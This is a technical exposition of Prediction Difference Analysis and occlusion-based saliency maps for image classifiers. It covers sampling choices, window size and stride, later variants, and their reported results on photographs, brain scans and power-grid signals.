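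A negative score means that the feature was evidence against the class, because the classifier becomes more certain of the class once the feature is removed. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is −2.58. In a photograph of a cockatoo classified by the network GoogLeNet, the bird's face supported the correct class, while parts of its body counted against that class. The second most probable class was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the network associated the white body with wolves.

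The logarithm of the odds stretches differences near 0 and 1. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the probability by only 0.009 but gives a score of 3.33, more than the drop from 0.9 to 0.6. At exactly 0 or 1 the logarithm is infinite, so the method first applies the Laplace correction to every probability:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. With 1,000 examples and 10 classes, a probability of 0 becomes 1/1010 and a probability of 1 becomes 1001/1010.

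Weight of evidence is a concept from information theory, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, later built another explanation method on it. Bayes' rule shows what it means here. If the class probabilities and the replacement values came from one consistent probability distribution, the score would equal

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i},\, c)}{p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i},\, \text{not } c)}.$$

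A score of 2.58 would then mean that, given the rest of the image, the feature's value is six times as likely if the class is correct as if it is not. A trained network and a rough model of pixels don't form such a distribution, so this interpretation is only approximate.

### Replacing a window

When a network takes tens of thousands of pixels as input, its output should hardly change if one of them is unknown. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore remove a window of $k \times k$ neighbouring pixels at once. The window has too many possible combinations of pixel values to sum over, so they sample a few at random.

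For marginal sampling, Prediction Difference Analysis replaces the contents of the window with contents copied from the same place in other images. For conditional sampling, it takes a larger patch of $l \times l$ pixels around the window and draws contents that fit the rest of that patch. Ideally the contents would fit the whole image, but a pixel depends mostly on its neighbours. The method also assumes that this dependence is the same everywhere in a photograph, so it uses a single model of patches for all positions.

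Their model is a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, which consists of a mean value for every pixel in the patch and a covariance for every pair. In their 2016 paper, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated both from about 25,000 patches of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Let $w$ denote the pixels in the window and $r$ the rest of the patch. The standard formulas for a normal distribution give the mean and covariance of the window's contents once the surrounding pixels are fixed:

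$$\mu_{w \mid r} = \mu_w + \Sigma_{wr}\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}(x_r - \mu_r), \qquad \Sigma_{w \mid r} = \Sigma_{ww} - \Sigma_{wr}\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}\Sigma_{rw}.$$

The mean is the best estimate of the window's pixels given the surrounding ones, and the covariance describes how far the samples scatter around it. With $k = 10$ and $l = 14$, the usual settings for photographs, the model samples 300 colour values for the window based on the 288 values in the two-pixel-wide border around it.

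The full algorithm takes an image, a class and a number of samples $S$, and works as follows:

1. Create two arrays the size of the image, one for scores and one for counts, and fill both with zeros.
2. Place the window at the first position and find the $l \times l$ patch around it, with the window as close to the centre as the image border allows.
3. Copy the image, draw new contents for the window and run the classifier on the altered copy. Repeat this until there are $S$ predictions.
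4. Average the $S$ probabilities of the class. The average estimates the probability with the window unknown.
5. Compute the weight of evidence, add it to the score of every pixel in the window, and add 1 to the count of each of these pixels.
6. Move the window by one pixel and repeat steps 2 to 5 until it has visited every position.
7. Divide each pixel's total score by its count.

Zintgraf and colleagues used 20 samples per window in 2016. In 2017 they used 10 and reported no significant difference when they used more. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 window positions at $k = 10$, so taking ten samples at each position requires 462,250 runs of the network.

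The division in the last step is necessary because a pixel in the middle of the image belongs to 100 windows and a corner pixel to only one. The averaging also makes a pixel's score depend on its neighbours. For example, if a signal has four features, the window has length 2, and the classifier uses only the second feature, the windows (1, 2) and (2, 3) might each score 2, and the window (3, 4) would score 0. After averaging, the four features have scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0. The first feature scores as high as the second, even though the classifier doesn't use it, because the only window that contains the first feature also contains the second.

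### What conditional sampling changes

With conditional sampling, a pixel gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. The first pixel in the black-and-white example matters to the classifier, but its conditional score is zero because its neighbour predicts its value. Its marginal score is $\log_2(9/2.33) \approx 1.95$.

The second pixel's conditional score is zero for the same reason, so removing one pixel at a time would suggest that neither has any influence. Removing both together gives a score of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$, because both pixels are then white or black with equal probability and the average prediction is 0.5. Conditional sampling therefore works best with windows large enough to contain the pixels that predict one another.

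Marginal sampling has the opposite weakness. Zintgraf and colleagues (2016) give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. Red may be common in photographs as a whole, but it is very unlikely there, and a network's response to it may reveal little about the original picture. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extrapolation, because breaking the dependence between features forces the model to make predictions in regions where it has seen little or no data.

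They use a linear function of two normally distributed features to illustrate the role of correlation. Suppose the function is $x_1 + x_2$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 2 on the actual input. Replacing $x_1$ with samples from its marginal distribution, which has mean 0, lowers the output by 2 on average. Under conditional sampling, the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 2$ is 1.8, so the output falls by only 0.2 on average.

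A feature that the model doesn't use can also get credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. If the function is just $x_2$, learning that $x_1 = 2$ when nothing else is known raises the expected output from 0 to 1.8. Prediction Difference Analysis avoids this because it starts from the full input and removes features. Removing $x_1$ while keeping $x_2$ leaves the output at 2, so the score for $x_1$ is zero under either kind of sampling.

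*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that remove features and argues for the conditional version. It concludes that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the two-pixel example, these axioms do require 0.9 once the second pixel is known to be white. This consistency is a good reason to use conditional sampling if the question is how much information a feature adds to the rest of the image. It is less convincing if the question is which pixels the network uses, because a network may rely heavily on a pixel that can be predicted perfectly from its neighbours.

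### Results on photographs

Zintgraf and colleagues demonstrated the method on the image classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the 16-layer VGG network. They compared marginal and conditional sampling on GoogLeNet's correct predictions for an ostrich and a saxophone. With conditional sampling, the scores were more concentrated around the object. Marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from those around them, most clearly on the saxophone. They used conditional sampling in all their later experiments.

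The networks often relied on different parts of the same picture. In the photograph of a balloon, VGG gave the basket far more weight than any other part. Its second-ranked class was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues presume that it had learned to distinguish the two by the square basket, since a parachute has a person hanging from it instead. In a photograph of a penguin in their 2016 paper, the head was evidence for the class in VGG and against it in AlexNet.

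The method can also explain the class scores before the softmax, where odds are not defined. Zintgraf and colleagues replace the weight of evidence there with the activation difference, the value of a neuron minus its average value over the samples:

$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z \mid \mathbf{h}) = z(\mathbf{h}) - \mathbb{E}_{p(h_i \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i})}\big[z(\mathbf{h})\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the set of values in one layer and $z$ is a neuron in a later layer. On AlexNet, the maps for different dog breeds diverged after the softmax, as did those for the three kinds of elephant. Some of this change may come from switching from activation differences to weight of evidence.

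The same formula also works for hidden neurons. To study GoogLeNet, Zintgraf and colleagues removed windows of the image and recorded how each neuron in a feature map responded. A feature map is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places, so they averaged the results over the group. Maps in the first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges. In a middle layer, one map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another to the background. In the last convolutional layer, only a few maps were active for each image, which suggests that they were highly specialised.

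These results are pictures, and interpreting them is a matter of judgement. Zintgraf and colleagues chose the main examples from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and added 34 randomly chosen images in an appendix. They didn't measure whether the highlighted pixels were the ones the networks used.

### Brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people from the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. The scans were three-dimensional maps of fractional anisotropy, a measure sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. The researchers expected patients to have lower fractional anisotropy on average. Each scan contained 902,629 voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels.

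The classifier was a logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a single weighted sum. Zintgraf and colleagues trained it on twelve slices of each scan, with 70 people in each group. Its cross-validation accuracy was 69.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For the explanations, they used windows of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels inside patches of 7 × 7 × 7. Because brain scans are aligned, a voxel's position affects its likely value. Making the sampling depend on a coarse grid of positions therefore made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

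Neuroscientists often explain such a classifier by plotting its weights, which gives the same plot for every patient. Prediction Difference Analysis gives a separate map for each scan. These maps also looked less noisy, and the patterns for patients and healthy people were clearly distinct.

The form of a logistic regression helps to explain both advantages. The logarithm of its odds is a weighted sum of the voxels, so removing a window $w$ changes it by approximately

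$$\mathrm{WE}_w \approx \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{j \in w} w_j\,\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{surroundings}]\big),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of voxel $j$. The score is a sum of the same weights, each multiplied by the voxel's deviation from its expected value. These deviations differ from person to person. The sum over 27 voxels and the averaging over overlapping windows smooth the map, so some of the reduction in noise would appear whether or not the highlighted regions had any medical meaning.

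Zintgraf and colleagues presented the study as a demonstration and wrote that they "claim no medical validity". No medical expert assessed the maps. The classifier was also wrong about three people in ten, so it would be a weak guide to the disease even if the maps explained it perfectly.

### One average patch in place of ten samples

Later versions of the method change either the sampling or the score. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, argue that ten samples are too few for a reliable average, and that a normal distribution fitted to a small patch is a poor model of natural images because it ignores the wider scene. They solve only the first problem, by filling each window once with the conditional mean $\mu_{w \mid r}$ and running the network once instead of ten times.

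The shortcut averages the network's inputs instead of its outputs. To justify this, Zhou and Kainz first replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean, which is the same as averaging the class scores and then applying the softmax. For two classes and two samples with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.6 and the normalised geometric mean is about 0.66. They then move the average back through the layers towards the input. This is exact for linear layers and introduces little error at a ReLU if the neuron's input rarely crosses zero.

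To check the approximation on AlexNet, they compared it with an average over 500 samples at one window position in each of 200 images. The error was very close to zero for more than half of the images. The remaining error could matter where a window has two very different likely contents. If a region is equally likely to be black or white, its conditional mean is grey, and the network's response to grey may be unlike its response to black or white.

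On five photographs, Zhou and Kainz's maps for VGG were less scattered than those of the original method. In a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave the highest scores to a stretch of wall. When Zhou and Kainz filled the windows with the mean of ten random samples instead of the exact conditional mean, the wall again got high scores. This suggests that sampling noise caused them, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues reported that using more than ten samples made no significant difference. Averaging over overlapping windows removes some of the noise, but evidently not all of it in this picture.

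Zhou and Kainz also derived an even simpler score, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the actual pixels and their conditional mean. This is gradient × input with the predicted pixels as a reference input. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the maps were too noisy to be very useful.

### Saturation and the contextual version

A more basic problem remains when several parts of an image support the same prediction. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, illustrate it with a classifier of three features that are each 0 or 1:

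$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3).$$

For the input (1, 1, 0), the probability is 1. Whichever feature is unknown, at least one of the others is still 1, so the prediction doesn't change and all three scores are zero.

They found similar behaviour when they tested five networks on a photograph of two zebras. Removing the head of one zebra changed AlexNet's probability of "zebra" by less than 0.0001 and lowered DenseNet's only from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Removing parts of the body even raised DenseNet's probability slightly.

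Gu and Tresp measured differences in probability, which makes changes near 1 look small. VGG's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 without the head. The rounded figures give a weight of evidence of about 2.3, nearly as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.6. The choice of score therefore explains some of the apparent saturation, but not all of it, because Gu and Tresp still found saturation in some networks, including ResNet, when they used class scores before the softmax.

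Their contextual version keeps one feature and removes all the others. The resulting drop, $R_{\setminus i} = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(x_i)$, is the joint score of everything except $x_i$, and they divide it equally among those features. A feature's final score is the sum of its shares:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{R_{\setminus j}}{n - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. In the example, keeping only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ leaves the output at 1, so $R_{\setminus 1}$ and $R_{\setminus 2}$ are 0. Keeping only $x_3$ lowers the output to 0, so $R_{\setminus 3}$ is 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive half each. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This calculation counts a missing feature as 0. Averaging over equally likely values of 0 and 1 would give 0.125, 0.125 and 0, with the same ranking.

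The contextual version can fail where the original succeeds. Suppose the classifier is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the third feature is irrelevant. With 0 again standing for a missing feature, the original method gives scores of 1, 1 and 0. But no single feature is enough for a positive output, so all three $R$ values are 1 and the contextual version gives every feature a score of 1. It ranks features by what each can do alone, so it can't detect evidence that works only in combination.

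For images, Gu and Tresp cut out a square patch, enlarge it to the network's input size and classify it alone, which takes far fewer runs than sampling the surroundings. They tested the maps on 1,000 images by covering the highest-scoring position with a 9 × 9 patch of constant colour and measuring the change in the logarithm of the odds. The contextual version beat both the original method and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of an image. The test covers only the highest point of each map. Gu and Tresp say that their method requires a classifier that can recognise parts of an object at other sizes and positions, and that it is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits.

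### PredDiff and interactions

*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) keeps the original idea of averaging over unknown features and develops its theory. It treats occlusion, which uses a single fixed replacement, as a special case of this averaging, along with filling a gap once with a generative model. Zintgraf and colleagues had already expected that better generative models would improve their maps but require more computation. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) uses one such model, a diffusion model, to fill removed regions of lung scans.

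Blücher and colleagues also clarify how the method relates to Shapley values. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added, while Prediction Difference Analysis measures only the effect of adding it last. In the example with the maximum of three features, again with 0 for a missing feature, $x_1$ has no effect when added after $x_2$ and an effect of 1 when added before it, so both features have a Shapley value of 0.5. The contextual version gives the same numbers here but not for the minimum at (1, 1, 1), where the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it doesn't approximate Shapley values in general. Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires predictions for all $2^n$ subsets.

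PredDiff can find such dependencies with less computation by measuring interactions between sets of features. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone from the maximum doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is 1, which shows that the two features can replace each other. Blücher and colleagues' measure works for any sets that don't overlap, such as two regions of an image, and the computation it needs grows only linearly.

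Interactions also affect the ordinary scores. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that under marginal sampling, a feature's score, measured as a difference in output, includes in full every interaction that involves the feature. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore scores 1 for the same interaction, and the two scores add up to 2.

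## How large should the occluded window be?

Anyone who uses Prediction Difference Analysis or occlusion has to choose the window's side length $k$ and its stride, the number of pixels the window moves at each step. DeepLIFT has neither setting, because its backward pass gives every pixel its own score.

The choice of $k$ is a trade-off. A small window may leave the prediction unchanged, because the neighbouring pixels carry the same information as the ones it removes. A large window blurs the map, since all the pixels inside it share one result, and it may remove several things at once. If a window covers both a dog's ear and its collar, the change in the output can't show which of them mattered.

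### One important pixel in a row of nine

A linear model shows how much blurring to expect. Suppose an image is a row of nine pixels, and only the fifth contributes to the output, so that removing it lowers the output by 6. With $k = 3$ and a stride of 1, there are seven windows. The three that contain the fifth pixel (3–5, 4–6 and 5–7) score 6 each, and the other four score 0. Prediction Difference Analysis then gives each pixel the average score of the windows that contain it.

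| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k = 3$, average over windows | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $k = 3$, score stored at the window's centre | – | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |

The averaged map peaks at the right pixel and the right height, but the peak is five pixels wide and the scores add up to 18 instead of 6. In one dimension, the score of a single important pixel spreads over $2k - 1$ pixels, and the total is $k$ times too large. In a two-dimensional image with $k = 10$, the spot is 19 × 19 pixels and the total is 100 times too large. These scores therefore lack completeness even for a linear model. Dividing them by $k^2$ would restore the total in the middle of an image but not near its edges, where pixels belong to fewer windows.

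Some implementations of occlusion store each window's score at its centre instead of averaging. The peak is then only three pixels wide but flat, so it doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Two maps made with the same $k$ can therefore differ in sharpness because of how the software combines the windows.

Blurring can also hide a gap between two features. If the fourth and sixth pixels each contribute 6 and the fifth contributes nothing, all three have an averaged score of 8. If the sixth pixel contributes −6 instead, the window over pixels 4–6 scores 0, and the fourth and sixth pixels have averaged scores of 4 and −4, smaller in magnitude than their contributions of 6 and −6.

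### Why a larger window can find different evidence

In a linear model with fixed replacement values, a window's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so the map for $k = 3$ is a blurred copy of the map for $k = 1$ and adds no information.

A larger window can detect pixels that matter only as a group. Suppose the output is 6 as long as at least one of pixels 4, 5 and 6 is intact, and 0 when all three are missing. With $k = 1$, every score is 0. With $k = 3$, the window over pixels 4–6 lowers the output to 0, and averaging over the windows that contain each pixel gives these three pixels a score of 2 each. Blurring the map from $k = 1$ could not produce these scores, because that map contains only zeros. With $k = 5$, three of the five windows cover all three pixels, and the highest score rises to 4.5.

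Conditional sampling gives a second reason to use a larger window, even for a linear model. A single missing pixel is usually easy to predict from its neighbours, so the samples stay close to the original. In the middle of a window with $k = 10$, the nearest known pixel is five pixels away, so the samples can differ much more.

Zintgraf and colleagues saw such differences when they explained one of AlexNet's predictions with several window sizes. For each window of width $k$, they drew the samples from a patch of width $l = k + 4$ pixels. They reported that the maps were not simple averages of one another and that they needed to remove several pixels together to get their results.

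### Sizes that researchers chose by eye

Zintgraf and colleagues started this test at $k = 1$ and expected no effect, but AlexNet's prediction changed measurably, especially for the more important pixels. However, the signs of the scores were hard to interpret at this size. Larger windows gave smoother maps, in which regions for and against the class were easier to tell apart, but very large windows made the maps blurry. For ImageNet photographs, they settled on $k = 10$ as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

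The Prediction Difference Analysis paper uses $k = 3$ for the brain scans. It also shows one patient's scan with several window sizes and suggests that clinicians should be able to adjust the size, because each setting might reveal something different. These pictures show only the voxels whose scores exceed 15% of the largest score, or 10% for $k = 2$. Some of the visible difference between window sizes may come from this lower threshold.

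Another research group tried occlusion with masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide to explain the class "tiger cat". They preferred 35 pixels, also as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A window this size covers about twelve times as many pixels as one with $k = 10$, but the two preferences are closer than that ratio suggests, because this group recorded one value per mask position, while Zintgraf and colleagues averaged over overlapping windows. A single important pixel would produce a spot 35 pixels wide in this group's map and 19 pixels wide in Zintgraf and colleagues' map.

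Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes and found that only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. Small squares may have left too much of the subject visible to change the prediction. Alternatively, the network may have responded to small details elsewhere, and the larger squares blurred these responses. The maps alone don't show which explanation is correct.

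This is a general problem with choosing a window by eye. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that match their expectations, even if another explanation is closer to what the network does. Someone who enlarges the window until the map covers the dog is partly choosing the map they expected to see.

### A test on 1,735 photographs

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how strongly occlusion maps depend on window size. They used two standard image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. The images were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

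The first experiment used two artificial images of a tennis ball on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels. The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other, and the windows were 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, the maps were blank with the three smallest windows, because each covered too little of the ball to change the prediction much. For the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the window until it was larger than the ball.

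This growth occurs because a wider window can hide the whole ball from more positions. A window 29 pixels wide can hide the 19-pixel ball from 11 positions along each axis, and a window 53 pixels wide can do so from 35. If the prediction collapses whenever the ball is hidden, the map for the wider window contains a square 35 pixels wide. A suitable window would have to match the object's size, which the user may not know and which can vary within one photograph.

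On the real photographs, Bansal and colleagues compared the map for a 29-pixel window with the maps for the other four sizes, all with a stride of 3. Their main measure was the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. In a second test, they changed the window from 53 pixels to 52 or 54. They also measured each map's error in locating the main object, using outlines drawn by people. The table gives this localisation error and its typical standard deviation across window sizes for the same image.

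| Network | Similarity, sizes 5–53 | Similarity, sizes 52–54 | Localisation error, sizes 5–53 | Localisation error, sizes 52–54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

Over the wide range of sizes, the average similarity for the four networks was 0.70. LIME's average similarity was even lower, at 0.63, when only its random seed changed. The average localisation error hardly depended on the range of sizes, but the error for an individual image varied greatly. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation over the wide range was about two thirds of the average error. An average over a data set can therefore look stable even when the explanation of a single image depends heavily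 on the window size.

Changing the window's width by one pixel left the maps almost the same, yet for the two standard networks the localisation error still varied by about a quarter of its average. Some of this variation may come from how Bansal and colleagues built their maps. With a stride of 3, a 53-pixel window has 58 positions along each side of the image, and a 54-pixel window has 57. They then enlarged the grid of scores to full image size, so a different number of positions shifts the whole map slightly.

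The centres of the 53-pixel windows span only 172 of the 224 pixels, so enlarging the map to fill the image stretches it by a factor of about 1.3. For 5-pixel windows, the factor is only 1.02. This unequal stretching would make the two maps differ somewhat even if both window sizes revealed the same evidence.

A high similarity isn't always a good sign either, because two almost blank maps can resemble each other. In a photograph of a large white fence, even occluding a 53-pixel window barely changed ResNet-50's prediction, and the scores were close to zero at every window size.

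Bansal and colleagues also used two tests that change pixels in order of their scores, highest first. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, and a good map gives a low result because the probability of the class falls quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to a black image, and a good map gives a high result. For ResNet-50, windows of 52–54 pixels averaged 0.60 on insertion, compared with 0.48 over the wide range. On deletion they averaged 0.26, slightly worse than 0.23 over the wide range. On all four networks, the larger windows did better at insertion and worse at localisation, so no single size is best for every purpose, even on a fixed set of photographs.

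### Stride and the number of runs

For a square image with $n$ pixels on each side, a stride $s$ and $S$ samples per window, the number of altered images that the network has to process is

$$S\left(\left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2,$$

where the brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. One more run is necessary for the original image. The table gives the results for an image with 224 pixels on each side and 10 samples per window.

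| Window $k$ | Stride | Windows | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 46,225 | 462,250 |
| 10 | 2 | 11,664 | 116,640 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,849 | 18,490 |
| 10 | 10 | 484 | 4,840 |
| 35 | 1 | 36,100 | 361,000 |

The stride affects the number of runs far more than the window size does. Doubling the stride cuts the number of runs by about three quarters, whereas using a 35-pixel window at stride 1 cuts it by only about a fifth.

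Zintgraf and colleagues needed an average of 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a GPU, using 10 samples, $k = 10$ and overlapping windows. Each brain scan took about half an hour on a CPU, even though the classifier was only a logistic regression.

Zhou and Kainz later estimated the running time from the speed of the networks alone. They rounded the number of runs up to 501,760, or 3,136 batches of 160 images. VGG took 3.3 seconds per batch on a Tesla K80 graphics card, or about 172 minutes in total. At the speeds they measured, AlexNet and GoogLeNet would take about 18 and 33 minutes, close to the times that Zintgraf and colleagues reported. Only VGG was much slower than reported, perhaps because of different hardware or software settings. Drawing the samples took another 5 minutes.

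Newer hardware shortens these times but doesn't change the number of runs. DeepLIFT needs only three passes through the network. A user who wants to compare sizes, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, has to repeat Prediction Difference Analysis for each window size.

A stride of 10 would reduce the 20, 30 and 70 minutes to about 13, 19 and 44 seconds if the time is proportional to the number of runs. Filling each window once with its expected contents, as Zhou and Kainz do, would then reduce the number of runs to 484. But the windows no longer overlap when the stride equals the window size, which has several drawbacks.

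Non-overlapping windows produce a map made of blocks, whose positions depend on where the first window starts. If only the fifth pixel in the row of nine matters, windows over pixels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 give scores of 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0. Starting the first window one pixel later moves the high scores to pixels 5–7, though neither the network nor the image has changed.

Important evidence can also be split between two windows. In the example where any one of pixels 4, 5 and 6 is enough to keep the output at 6, a window over pixels 4–6 removes all three. If the windows cover pixels 2–4 and 5–7, each leaves at least one of the three intact, and the map is blank. With a stride of 1, one window always covers all three.

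Rounding can also leave part of the image unexamined. With $k = 10$ and a stride of 10, the 22 windows along each side cover only 220 pixels, so the last four rows and columns get no score. An extra window at the far edge covers them.

A stride of half the window avoids most of these difficulties with a moderate amount of computation. At $k = 10$ and a stride of 5, most pixels belong to four windows, and the method needs 4% as many runs as at stride 1.

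### Segments and several sizes at once

Instead of using a single square window, a method can remove regions that follow the contents of the image. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that square windows scatter the scores within an object and spread them into the background. Their method divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with a similar appearance, and removes one superpixel at a time.

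The right size isn't known in advance, so the method divides the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions in turn. It removes each region by filling it with background-like colours, estimated from the regions along the edge of the image. The resulting drop in the prediction becomes the score of every pixel in the region, with negative scores set to zero. The final map is the average of the five maps.

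The method draws only one sample per region, so it needs $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62$ runs. It took about 5 seconds per image with GoogLeNet, while Zintgraf and colleagues reported 30 minutes for the same network on different hardware.

One example is a photograph of a Samoyed and a dog of another breed on grass. With 16 regions, each dog was a single superpixel. Removing the Samoyed lowered the probability of its class from 70.63% to 0.01%, while removing the other dog or the grass had little effect. With very few regions, the Samoyed didn't stand out as clearly. By contrast, a coarse division captured the shape of a violin that filled more of its picture, and finer divisions added detail.

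Seo and colleagues also tested how well the maps matched the object in 100 photographs with a plain white background. Overall, their method's maps covered more of the object and included less background than those from the original Prediction Difference Analysis and four other methods. This test favours their approach, because superpixels easily trace an object on white and replacing it with colours from the edge of the image removes it cleanly. A map also scores better for covering the whole object, even if the network used only part of it.

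The sharp outlines in such maps come from the segmentation, so they are not evidence that the network uses the object's outline. Bansal and colleagues suspect the same effect in LIME, which also removes superpixels. When they changed LIME's random seed, the edges in the maps stayed similar even where the scores changed. They attribute this to the fixed segmentation.

Segments don't remove the choice of size either, since the user still has to decide how many to use. In LIME, changing the number of segments made the average insertion results vary 130 times as much as changing the random seed did. Averaging several scales avoids relying on a single scale but hides which one produced a score. A region with a moderate average may have mattered greatly at one scale and not at all at the others, so the separate maps are worth keeping.

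### A window that fits the signal

Some data have a natural unit of length, and the window can match it. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) uses occlusion to explain a network that recognises disturbances in a power grid's voltage, such as brief drops, spikes and distorted waves. Each signal covers ten cycles of a 50-hertz wave and contains 640 samples, each a single voltage measurement.

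Chen and colleagues chose a window of 64 samples, or one cycle, the shortest that can remove a full period of a disturbance that repeats in every cycle. A shorter window would cut out part of a wave, and the network's output might then change because of the break in the wave as well as the missing evidence. The stride was 8 samples (an eighth of a cycle, or 2.5 milliseconds), which gives 73 positions, so one map requires 74 runs, including one on the original signal. To measure uncertainty, they computed 100 maps per signal from slightly different versions of the network, which raised the total to 7,400 runs.

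The signals came from a generator, so Chen and colleagues knew exactly where each disturbance was and could test the window size by measurement instead of by eye. For a disturbance n samples long, they took the n highest-scoring samples and measured their overlap with the true location, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. They also measured the share of the total score inside the disturbance, and kept the stride at 8 in all tests. The table gives both measures for the average of the 100 maps, and the overlap for a more cautious map that assigns each sample the 25th percentile of its 100 scores.

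| Window in samples | Cycles | Overlap, cautious map | Overlap, average map | Share of score inside, average map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ¼ | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 32 | ½ | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 128 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The overlap rose until the window reached one cycle and then levelled off, which supports the choice of 64 samples. These averages probably understate the effect, because in 8 of the 15 types of disturbance nearly the whole signal is disturbed, so any map would get an overlap close to 1. The drop of about 0.08 between 64 and 16 samples must therefore come almost entirely from the other seven types, where it averages about 0.18. The share of the score inside the disturbance changed much less than the overlap did.

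A one-cycle window was too long for the briefest events. In maps from the unaltered network, the overlap was 0.67 for drops in voltage but only 0.26 for single impulses, 0.03 for notches and 0.02 for spikes. Between 1% and 3% of the score fell inside each of these last three kinds of event.

Blurring alone would produce shares of this size. As in the row of nine pixels, averaging over a window of $k$ samples leaves a single important sample with only $1/k$ of the total score, or 1.6% for a 64-sample window. The low figures are therefore not evidence that the network ignored the spikes. Chen and colleagues attribute them to both the network and the method's resolution. The test of window sizes combines all types of disturbance, so a shorter window might still be better for spikes.

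### Choosing and reporting a window

When Bansal and colleagues published their study in 2020, they wrote that nobody knew how to choose the window size for occlusion. The evidence since then doesn't provide a universal value, but it supports the following procedure:

1. Start from the size of the things that might matter, measured in the pixels that the network receives. If the data have a natural unit, such as one cycle of a wave, begin with that. Otherwise choose several sizes, each about twice the last.
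2. Compute a rough map for each size with a stride of half the window. For a 224-pixel image and 10 samples, windows of 10, 20 and 40 pixels require 23,900 runs in total, about 5% of the cost of one map at $k = 10$ and stride 1.
3. If a map is almost blank, remove a much larger region before concluding that nothing there matters. A large drop in the output means that the first window was too small to remove all the evidence.
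4. Choose the smallest window whose main regions remain at the next larger size. If the regions differ, keep both maps, because the difference may reveal evidence that several parts of the image share.
5. Repeat the chosen map with a smaller stride or a different starting position, and with new samples. Features that move or disappear are too uncertain to interpret.
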